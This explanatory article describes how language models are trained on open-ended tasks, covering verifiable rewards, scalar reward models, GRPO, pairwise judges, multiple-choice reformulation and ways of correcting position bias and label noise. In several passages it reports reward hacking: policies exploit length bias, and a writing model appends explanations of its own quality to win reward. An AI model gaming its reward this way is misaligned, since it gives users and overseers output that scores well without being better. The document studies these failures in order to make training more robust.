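# Training language models on tasks with no right answer: pairwise judges and multiple-choice reformulation

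## What makes a reward checkable, and what do open-ended tasks lack?

Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour behaviour that earns a high reward. To train a large language model this way, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function gives each answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make text like the high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The optimiser has no other evidence of which answers were good, so the method is only as reliable as the reward function.

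For arithmetic and computer code, a short program can check the answer. Nobody has such a program for a story, advice about a quarrel with a sibling, or the right tone for a letter of complaint, and these open-ended tasks are a large part of what people bring to language models. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, cite OpenAI figures in which writing accounts for about a quarter of all use and about 40% of work-related messages. Researchers have tried two substitutes for such a program: letting a language model compare two answers and turning its verdict into the reward, or recasting the task as a multiple-choice question with a stored correct option.

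### A sum, a fact and a poem

The correct answer to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" is 408. If the policy puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, a program can extract it and compare it with 408. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this method and a similar one for programming problems, where a compiler runs the policy's code against test cases. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used rules like these wherever it could, on the grounds that they resist manipulation.

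Some questions have a correct answer that can be worded in several ways. Suppose the question is "Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War?" and the reference answer is "the Peace of Westphalia". If a policy writes "the Westphalian treaties of 1648", it is right, but a program comparing strings would mark it wrong. DeepSeek gave such cases to a language model, which decides whether the response matches the reference.

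The prompt "Write a short poem about a disused lighthouse" has no reference answer to match. Using a few excellent lighthouse poems as references would not help much, since a good new poem might resemble none of them. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) gives the general reasons: success on open-ended tasks is ambiguous and has several dimensions, many different answers can be valid, and one answer can satisfy part of a request while failing another. For example, a poem can scan perfectly but not be about a lighthouse. DeepSeek's reward model scores creative writing using only the question and the answer.

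(A rule can check *parts* of a poem. If the prompt asks for fourteen lines without the letter "e", a program can count lines and look for the letter. Doggerel can pass both tests.)

*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a training pipeline that still divides the work this way. It uses exact matching for deterministic answers, test cases for code, learned models to judge whether a free-form answer is equivalent to a reference, and a preference model for search tasks.

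### Training on what a program can check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, is reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks each answer against a known result. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. They kept the objective of an older method and swapped its learned reward model for a verification function:

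$$v(x,y) = \alpha \text{ if the answer } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

They set α to 10. Training then maximises the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty works as a leash: without it, a policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Their checkers covered school word problems (extract the last number, compare), competition mathematics, and instructions with testable constraints, for roughly 30,000 prompts in all. On the word problems, the score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

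A rule-based reward is attractive because it has no preferences for the model to exploit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the only remaining way to fail is an answer that passes the check without being correct, as when code exploits weak test cases. This slightly understates the risk, because an accurate check on one skill does not protect the others. *Tulu 3* reports that average scores across benchmarks fell as the policy moved far from its starting point, even though the verifier worked as intended.

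### Turning preferences into scores

For tasks like the poem, the standard approach before RLVR was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They had found that in some domains people can compare clips more easily than score them. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

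Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to a general-purpose assistant in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The researchers used these pairs to train a *scalar reward model*, a language model whose word-predicting last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns this score without any written reasoning.

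The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below.

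The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another poem's score, and doesn't show by itself whether a poem is good or bad.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and labellers in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had already found significant disagreement between labellers who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. They also warned that a policy trained this way has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

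Length was the biggest quirk. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies against scalar reward models on three datasets, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On one set of long-form questions, only 2% of the gain in reward remained; the other 98% came from writing more. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half remained. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. The resulting policy beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. This small difference suggests that the reward model had learned little about quality, although longer answers can be more informative and the simulated annotators who made the comparisons may themselves favour length.

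Part of the cause is that longer responses are over-represented among the "chosen" answers in preference datasets (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Other surface features can also earn reward, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026). In creative writing, so can self-justification. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing model against a scalar reward model and found that it appended explanations of how well its text met the request. These explanations averaged 417 in length, compared with 1,872 for the whole response.

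Better data has changed these faults without removing them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking. Each model compared right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, in concise or wordy versions. An older model was biased towards wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, were biased against wordy answers and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. All five were biased towards confident answers, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

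### One group of four answers

A reward still has to become a change in the policy. Most recent work on this subject uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The earlier standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of this *group* serves as the expectation. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

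$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy writes four lighthouse poems and a reward model scores them 7, 5, 4 and 4. The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22.

| Poem | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
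|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +2 | +1.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −0.82 |

Training raises the probability of every word in poem 1 and lowers it for every word in poems 3 and 4. Poem 2 contributes no training signal. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing a probability, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference model.

Rewards from a verifier are simpler. If one of four attempts at the sum is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

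Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on a completion's value relative to its peers on the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good match for reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons. But it is a drawback when the reward is a matter of taste, because training reinforces the best of four poems even if all four are bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, so poems scored 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 get exactly the same advantages as four attempts at a sum when only one is right. The correct sum is reinforced because it is right, while the top poem is reinforced for a lead of 0.01, which might come from something as minor as an exclamation mark.

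### Why checkable tasks are not enough

Training on mathematics can partly avoid this problem, because some of the benefit spreads to open-ended tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, each with 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser, changing only the prompts and the source of reward. They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline system, with a correction for length. The untrained model won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised that to 29.9%, even though the training included no conversation.

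Training on chat prompts with a scalar reward model raised the score to 61.2%. More checkable data did not close the gap. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, reached 30.3%. The chat-trained model also nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on a mathematics test, scoring 79.2% against 79.8%.

Some of that gap may arise because the learned model that supplied the reward and the language model that graded the responses have similar preferences. But the gap persisted on a second benchmark that discounts length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%), so verbosity alone does not explain it. Improving open-ended responses seems to require a reward that varies with their quality, which the scalar reward model provides despite its faults.

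### Two substitutes for a check

The two newer methods try to keep that responsiveness and get back some of the sturdiness of a rule.

In the first approach, the policy still writes poems. A second language model, called a *generative reward model* or *judge*, reads two of them together, writes an assessment, and ends with scores or a verdict that a program can read. In Jia and colleagues' version, a poem gets a reward of 1 if the judge scores it above the other poem, and −1 otherwise.

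In the second method, *multiple-choice reformulation*, the policy judges poems instead of writing them. It receives the prompt and two finished poems from a preference pair, labeled A and B in random order, and has to name the better one. The reward is 1 if its letter matches the poem recorded as chosen, and 0 otherwise.

Neither the pairwise judge nor the multiple-choice format establishes that a poem is good, though both resemble RLVR in that a program returns a number by a fixed rule. With the judge, the program verifies that one number in the judge's text is larger than another. Jia and colleagues trained their judge by rewarding it for ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one, so its scores are based on recorded preferences. With multiple choice, the program verifies that two letters match, and one of those letters records which poem a person or a model preferred. Often it was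 a model. For example, to train *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek assembled 66,000 preference pairs by asking an earlier model to judge each pair four times in random order.

A *quasi-verifiable reward* looks like a check, but it tests agreement with a recorded preference or a judge's verdict rather than with a fact. "Quasi" is a better prefix than "pseudo" because the program does apply the same rule every time. Someone who doubts the recorded answer to 17 × 24 can redo the multiplication to see whether it is right, but someone who doubts the recorded preference between the two poems can only ask more people and get a percentage. Zhang and colleagues write that correctness is well defined within the multiple-choice question, which is true, but a correct answer there is one that matches the recorded preference.

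Whether a rule or a neural network does the checking is a separate matter, and it is easy to run the two together:

| | Target: a fact | Target: a preference |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed rule computes the reward** | The sum, matched against 408 | The letter, matched against the stored option |
| **A learned model computes the reward** | The treaty, matched against a reference answer | The poem, scored alone or compared by a judge |

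Grading the treaty question requires a fallible model to recognise paraphrases of the correct answer, but the reward still depends on historical fact. Multiple-choice reformulation checks answers automatically, as RLVR does, but its reward measures agreement with preferences, as in RLHF.

### From (A) and (B) to the judge

Researchers were asking language models to express preferences as a choice between options before the name RLVR existed. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful text. They showed a language model a conversation, a written principle and two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), ending with the words "The answer is:". They used the probabilities the model gave each option as a graded label, such as 80 to 20, for 182,831 comparisons. These labels trained an ordinary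 preference model, which then scored the policy's answers. The model's choices were therefore used as labels, whereas in multiple-choice reformulation the policy itself chooses and is rewarded for its choice. The same work showed an early sign of trouble, as policies trained for too long began adding stock reassurance to their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for using a language model to evaluate answers. They wanted to rank chatbots, not train them. They tested three methods: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

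Generative reward models write out their verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, list five such systems from 2024. They distinguish *pointwise* scoring, which gives each answer its own score, from *pairwise* scoring, which picks the better of two. They also note that a scalar model returns the same number every time it scores the same answer, while a generative model can write several different assessments, and adding up their scores gives a finer and often more accurate result.

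RLVR became widespread in 2025, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, attributes to the success of DeepSeek-R1. R1's precursor, R1-Zero, trained with only rule-based rewards and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics exam, but it remained weak at writing. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It had no alternative for general tasks, but it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps risked the same exploitation. Later that year, Jia and colleagues at Alibaba proposed pairwise judges, and Zhang and colleagues at Baidu proposed multiple-choice questions, as ways to train on such tasks for longer.

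*Sailing by the Stars* also reports that for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math, random or even incorrect rewards worked about as well as correct ones. A policy can therefore improve under a new reward even if that reward carries no information about quality. The finding concerns mathematics and may not extend to writing, but it is relevant to the results of Jia and colleagues, who built on a Qwen model, and of Zhang and colleagues, who did so in two of their three experiments.

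## How is a model trained to say which of two answers is better?

A capable chat model can compare two poems without being trained as a judge, but it may not do so reliably. When Jia and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as a pairwise judge, it agreed with recorded preferences about writing less often than the judge they later trained. It also gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

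That judge began as Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model with no instruction training. Turning it into a judge took four steps: choosing preference pairs, designing a prompt that makes the model state its criteria, fine-tuning the model on a small set of good judgments, and training it further with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the pairs

The team had about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing, mostly in Chinese. They trained a scalar reward model on all of them and used it to score both answers in each writing pair. They then kept the pairs whose chosen answer scored high and beat the rejected one by a wide margin, which left about 10,000.

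This filter probably removes many bad labels, since a small or negative gap can mean that the annotator made a mistake or that the two answers were nearly equal. But it also removes good labels that don't match the scalar model's scores. For example, if an annotator preferred a short, plain poem to a long, ornate one, but the scalar model scores longer poems higher, the filter removes the pair. The judge trains only on pairs where the annotator and the scalar model agree, so it may pick up some of the scoring biases of the model it is meant to replace.

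### Criteria before scores

The researchers put general principles of good writing in the judge's prompt. After reading the request and both answers, the judge adds principles specific to that case. For the lighthouse poem, a general principle might be that the text should do what the user asked, and a specific one might be that the poem should convey disuse, not just describe a lighthouse. The judge then critiques both answers and ends with their two scores in a box, each a decimal between 0 and 10.

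Jia and colleagues adapted this design from *self-principled critique tuning*, which Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University developed for a more general judge. That judge scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10 and can handle one, two or many answers in the same format. Jia and colleagues limited their judge to two answers because they found this made training simpler and comparisons more accurate.

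Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. They had models score answers with no principles, with principles the models wrote themselves, and with principles that had already led GPT-4o to the right verdict on the pair in question. The figures are the percentage of correct verdicts on two benchmark subsets, one of difficult chat comparisons and one of instruction-following:

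| Model | Principles | Difficult chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases. Filtered principles helped in all four, but the researchers had used the answer key to select them. This shows that useful principles exist, but not that a model can find them unaided. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write principles. Leaving the principles out of the finished judge, built on Gemma-2-27B, lowered its average score across several benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

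### A thousand worked examples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. If a base model rarely produces a readable pair of scores, there are few successes to reinforce, so both teams began with a *cold start*, a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the task done well.

Jia and colleagues took 1,000 of their 10,000 pairs and presented each in both orders, which made 2,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles, a critique and scores for each prompt. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude scored the chosen answer higher in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, on which they trained the Qwen model for one epoch.

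Requiring the right verdict twice is stricter than requiring it once, but a judge that flipped a coin each time would still pass on a quarter of the pairs. The test also checks only the scores, so a critique with poor reasons stays in the training set if its scores favor the right answer.

Liu and colleagues' version, *rejective fine-tuning*, also discards judgments with the wrong winner, along with any question that the model judges correctly on every attempt, since such a question is too easy to teach much. For questions that the model almost never judged correctly, the researchers tried revealing the best answer in the prompt and asking for a critique that led to it. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, as one might expect when the prompt gives away the answer.

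The cold start helped but was not essential. Without these selected critiques, reinforcement learning still raised the score of Liu and colleagues' judge from 66.1 to 68.7, close to the full recipe's 69.9.

### Rewarding a verdict

The next stage trains the judge itself with reinforcement learning. The judge writes a group of critiques for each pair, a program extracts the two scores at the end of each critique, and GRPO reinforces the critiques whose reward is above the group's average. Jia and colleagues' judge receives an accuracy reward of 1 when it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, −1 when it scores it below, and 0 for a tie.

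A separate format reward is 1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise.

The judge had trouble telling similar answers apart, so its training includes a margin rule. If the chosen answer wins by less than 2 points, the program multiplies the accuracy reward by the gap divided by 2. Suppose the judge gives the chosen poem 7.5 and the rejected poem 6.8. It ranks the poems correctly, but the gap is only 0.7, so the accuracy reward is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. Adding the format reward of 1 gives a total of 1.35.

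Here is that critique in a group with three others on the same pair:

| Chosen poem | Rejected poem | Accuracy reward | With format reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.35 | 1.35 | +0.36 |
| 8.5 | 6.0 | 1 | 2 | +1.26 |
| 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 6.9 | 7.4 | −1 | 0 | −1.50 |

All four critiques have valid scores, so the format reward adds 1 to each and has no effect on the advantages. It matters only when some critiques in the group break the format.

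The margin rule gives a correct verdict less reward when the stated gap is narrow, but it deducts a full point for any wrong verdict, whether the judge misses by 0.1 or by 5. A judge that is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong about a pair therefore does best, on average, by stating a gap of at least 2. The rule may well teach the judge to look harder for differences, as its designers intended, but it also rewards exaggerating them, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much better one poem is.

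Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it gives the best answer the single highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie for the top counts as a mistake. They had no format reward and relied on a larger KL penalty to preserve the output format the judge already used.

### Making the order irrelevant

After its cold start, Jia and colleagues' judge favoured the *second* answer, the opposite of Claude's habit, even though every pair in its training set appeared in both orders. Reinforcement learning on balanced data gradually brought the share of verdicts for the first answer to about 50%, but the share still swung from one batch to the next. To steady it, the researchers introduced a position-bias weight, which multiplies the advantage of each correct verdict:

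- If the chosen answer came first, the weight is the number of verdicts in the batch for the second answer, divided by half the batch size.
- If the chosen answer came second, the weight is the number of verdicts for the first answer, divided by half the batch size.

If 120 of the 200 verdicts in a batch favour the first answer, a correct verdict for a first answer has a weight of 80 / 100 = 0.8, and a correct verdict for a second answer has a weight of 120 / 100 = 1.2. The critique with scores of 7.5 and 6.8 had an advantage of 0.36. The weight reduces this to 0.29 if the chosen poem came first and raises it to 0.44 if it came second. Wrong verdicts keep their original advantages. The swings between batches became visibly smaller with this weighting.

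The weight depends on totals for the batch, which can hide poor judging. A judge that ignored the content of the answers, but picked the first answer in half of the difficult pairs and the second in the other half, would show a perfect 50% split.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, dealt with order one pair at a time. The team, at the software company Salesforce, had noticed that judges changed their verdicts more often after a swap when the questions were harder, which suggested guessing. Their method places both orders of a pair in a single GRPO group, with 16 critiques for each order. A critique earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus or minus 0.5 for format. Its advantage is the sum of two terms:

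$$A = \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{both orders}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{both orders}}} + \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{this order}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{this order}}}$$

Suppose a judge with a bias towards first answers is right in 14 of 16 critiques when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. If all the formats are valid, the advantages are:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
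|---|---|---|
| Better answer first | +1.26 | −3.78 |
| Better answer second | +2.61 | −1.71 |

A correct verdict that goes against the bias is reinforced about twice as much as one that goes along with it. The second term alone would favour such verdicts. The first term compares both orders with one shared average, so the judge gains nothing from doing well in one order at the expense of the other.

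Xu and colleagues' starting judge picked the same answer in both orders 68.9% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. Ordinary GRPO with balanced labels raised this to 73.4%. Showing every pair in both orders as separate examples raised it to 77.7% but doubled the training time. The new method reached 81.1% without the extra time. Both terms were needed, since training with only the shared average left consistency at 69.4%.

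This is good evidence that the method works on questions with right answers, the only kind in its training data. Xu and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs from mathematics problems and logical reading questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Training on these pairs made the judge worse at some more subjective comparisons. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions. A second judge, built from a weaker general model, improved on both. Whether the method would make a judge of poems more consistent is untested. A consistent judge could also have poor taste, since one that always picks the longer poem gives the same verdict whichever poem comes first.

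### Running out of useful pairs

Jia and colleagues had to stop training their judge early because training became too slow. The judge learns little from a pair when its critiques of that pair are all right or all wrong, so they used *dynamic sampling*, which generates critiques for more pairs than a batch needs and discards the pairs with unanimous results. As training went on, the judge reached the same verdict every time on more and more pairs, and eventually dynamic sampling was discarding over 95% of them. The judge then had to write critiques for more than 20 pairs, on average, to obtain one usable pair.

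Accuracy on the test pairs had not clearly levelled off by then, so the researchers thought the judge they went on to use was probably sub-optimal.

Some of the waste may have been avoidable. Under the margin rule, two critiques that both pick the right poem can earn different rewards, one for a gap of 0.7 and the other for a gap of 2.5. The filter checks only whether the verdicts are right, so it discards a group whose critiques are all correct even when their rewards differ. Labels more detailed than "chosen" and "rejected" would also let the model learn more from a unanimous group.

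### Scores, rankings and principles at NVIDIA

NVIDIA uses labels of this kind to train judges for its Nemotron language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge built from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasons before it answers. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses, works through their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. According to NVIDIA's (2025) notes on the released model, 1 means that response 1 is much better, 3 that it is slightly better, 4 that response 2 is slightly better, and 6 that response 2 is much better. The scale has no midpoint, so the judge has to favor one response.

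The reward is the negative of the judge's total distance from the labels:

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|$$

Here $P$ marks the judge's predictions and $G$ the labels, for the two helpfulness scores ($h1$ and $h2$) and the ranking ($r$). $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the format and 0 otherwise. The best possible reward is 0. Suppose the labels are 4 and 3 for helpfulness and 3 for ranking, which makes response 1 slightly better:

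| Judge's scores | Judge's ranking | Picks the right response? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | Yes | −2 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | No | −3 |
| 5 and 2 | 1 | Yes | −4 |

The last judgment picks the right response but exaggerates how much better it is, and it earns less than the third, which picks the wrong response by a little. Jia and colleagues' rule would give the last judgment full marks and penalize the third. NVIDIA's reward discourages exaggeration and distinguishes near misses from larger errors. But it treats a step from 3 to 4 on the ranking scale, which reverses the verdict, as no worse than a step from 2 to 3. It also depends on annotators using the scales in similar ways, so that one doesn't give a 3 where another would give a 4.

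The labels come from human judgments in HelpSteer3, user votes on a public chatbot comparison site, and synthetic safety data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had already used GRPO to teach a judge to predict rankings and helpfulness scores. For Nano, NVIDIA also added a copy of each pair with the responses swapped. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge with the same design.

NVIDIA's later judges can also work from criteria that someone supplies. The idea comes from *RLBFF* (2025), which extracts yes-or-no principles from human feedback and trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies them. NVIDIA used such a judge to guide the behaviour of Nemotron 3 Super, a mid-sized model, on safety and on questions about its identity, according to the model's documentation, *RLHF (Stage 3)*.

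NVIDIA built a judge with 550 billion parameters for its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. It explains in its technical report that more capable policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in reward models, particularly smaller ones. Judges that reason first had reduced the problem but not removed it. If the prompt lists several principles, the judge produces its three numbers for each principle and then an overall set. Only the overall scores count as reward. If the prompt lists no principles, the judge assesses general helpfulness.

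In an example from NVIDIA (2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One response says it has no access to live data, and the other describes the city's typical temperatures. The judge is given the principle that a response should admit to lacking live data. This favours the first response, although the second might be more useful to someone packing for a trip. A developer can change the principle without retraining the judge, and because it is written down, people can read and dispute at least that part of the judge's criteria.

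### Opinions as the answer key

Except in Xu and colleagues' work, the rewards that train these judges are themselves quasi-verifiable. Many or all of the labels record what a person or a model preferred, and the program cannot check whether a label is good.

Training treats the annotator's choice as correct, even when it is a mistake. Suppose a hurried annotator picks the poem with the neater rhymes, though most careful readers would pick the other. A critique that explains why the other poem is better, and scores it 8 to 6, receives a reward of −1, while a critique that praises the neat rhymes for no good reason receives +1.

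How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so over thousands of pairs they mostly weaken the training signal. But if annotators regularly favour longer answers or a confident tone, the judge can get more reward by learning the same preference, and it will then apply that preference to every answer it compares. The filters described earlier remove some mislabelled pairs. Dynamic sampling, for instance, discards a mislabelled pair if the judge disagrees with the label every time, but keeps it if the judge sometimes agrees.

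One response is to rely less on the labels. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges at the Chinese search company Baidu on the judges' own past verdicts. The judge compares each pair eight times, and the program averages the verdicts, counting the first answer as −1 and the second as +1. It then adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum determines the new label. For example, if five verdicts favour the first answer and three favour the second, the current average is −0.25. If one earlier label was for the first answer and three were for the second, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the new label is the second answer. The three critiques that favoured the second answer receive a reward of +1, and the other five receive −1.

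The labels produced this way matched human ones 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% by the end. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on them averaged 73.5 across five benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for one trained on human labels and 70.9 for the untrained model. Without the stored labels, the average fell to 70.4.

Liang and colleagues describe this as training without human annotations, which is a little too strong, because they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Voting also can't reveal a bias that all eight verdicts share. If the judge always favours confident answers, its verdicts will agree, and the reward will strengthen the bias.

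ConsistRM gives a bonus of 0.1 to correct verdicts whose critiques are most similar in meaning to the others in the group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, instead compare critiques with ones written by humans. They worry that a judge can easily guess which of two answers is better. A model that arrives at 408 for 17 × 24 has probably multiplied correctly, but a judge with no understanding of poetry will pick the better of two poems half the time, and training will reinforce whatever reasons it gave. In one of their examples, a judge comparing two explanations of the French Revolution picks the right one for its structure and calls both factually correct, but the human annotator had rejected the other for its historical errors.

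The researchers measured how often this happens by comparing critiques from several judges with the reasons human annotators had written. Among correct verdicts, the critique did not match the human reasons in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On mathematics problems, right answers with faulty reasoning were very rare.

Their remedy is to grade the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. A wrong verdict scores 0, a right verdict scores 1, and a right verdict whose critique shares enough main points with the human critique gets a bonus. On held-out pairs, two small judges trained with the bonus did better than the same judges trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a model to predict the reward for pairs without one. The bonus reduces the relative reward for lucky guesses, but it still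 measures agreement with one annotator, so a judge gets no credit for noticing a real flaw that the annotator missed.

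## How do comparisons become a reward for each answer?

A trained judge can read two poems and pick the better one, but GRPO needs a number for every poem in the group. If the policy has written eight poems about the lighthouse, researchers must choose which poems the judge compares and how to convert its verdicts into eight rewards. Asking the judge to score each poem alone would be simpler and take only eight calls. The main argument against scoring poems alone is about what happens once the policy is good.

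### When single scores bunch together

As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt become more alike. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. They found that a judge scoring such answers one at a time gave them scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, each answer's score varied about as much as scores differed between answers. They call this *discriminative collapse*. The spread between answers in one round of scoring already includes the judge's noise, so if the two are similar in size, little of the spread can reflect real differences between the answers. The paper's illustration comes from a single query, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

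*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a simple model of the damage. The judge's score is the answer's true reward plus a random error $\xi$, drawn from a normal distribution. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the gap it sees for answer $j$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_j = \Delta_j + (\xi_j - \bar{\xi})$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the true gap and $\bar{\xi}$ is the group's average error. If the error outweighs the true gap, the advantage can have the wrong sign. Take a group of eight and a poem that is truly one standard deviation better than average. If the typical error is as large as the true spread between poems, this poem gets a negative advantage 14% of the time. If the error is twice the spread, the figure is 30%, and at four times the spread it is 39%, not far from a coin flip. As the poems become more alike, the spread shrinks but the error need not.

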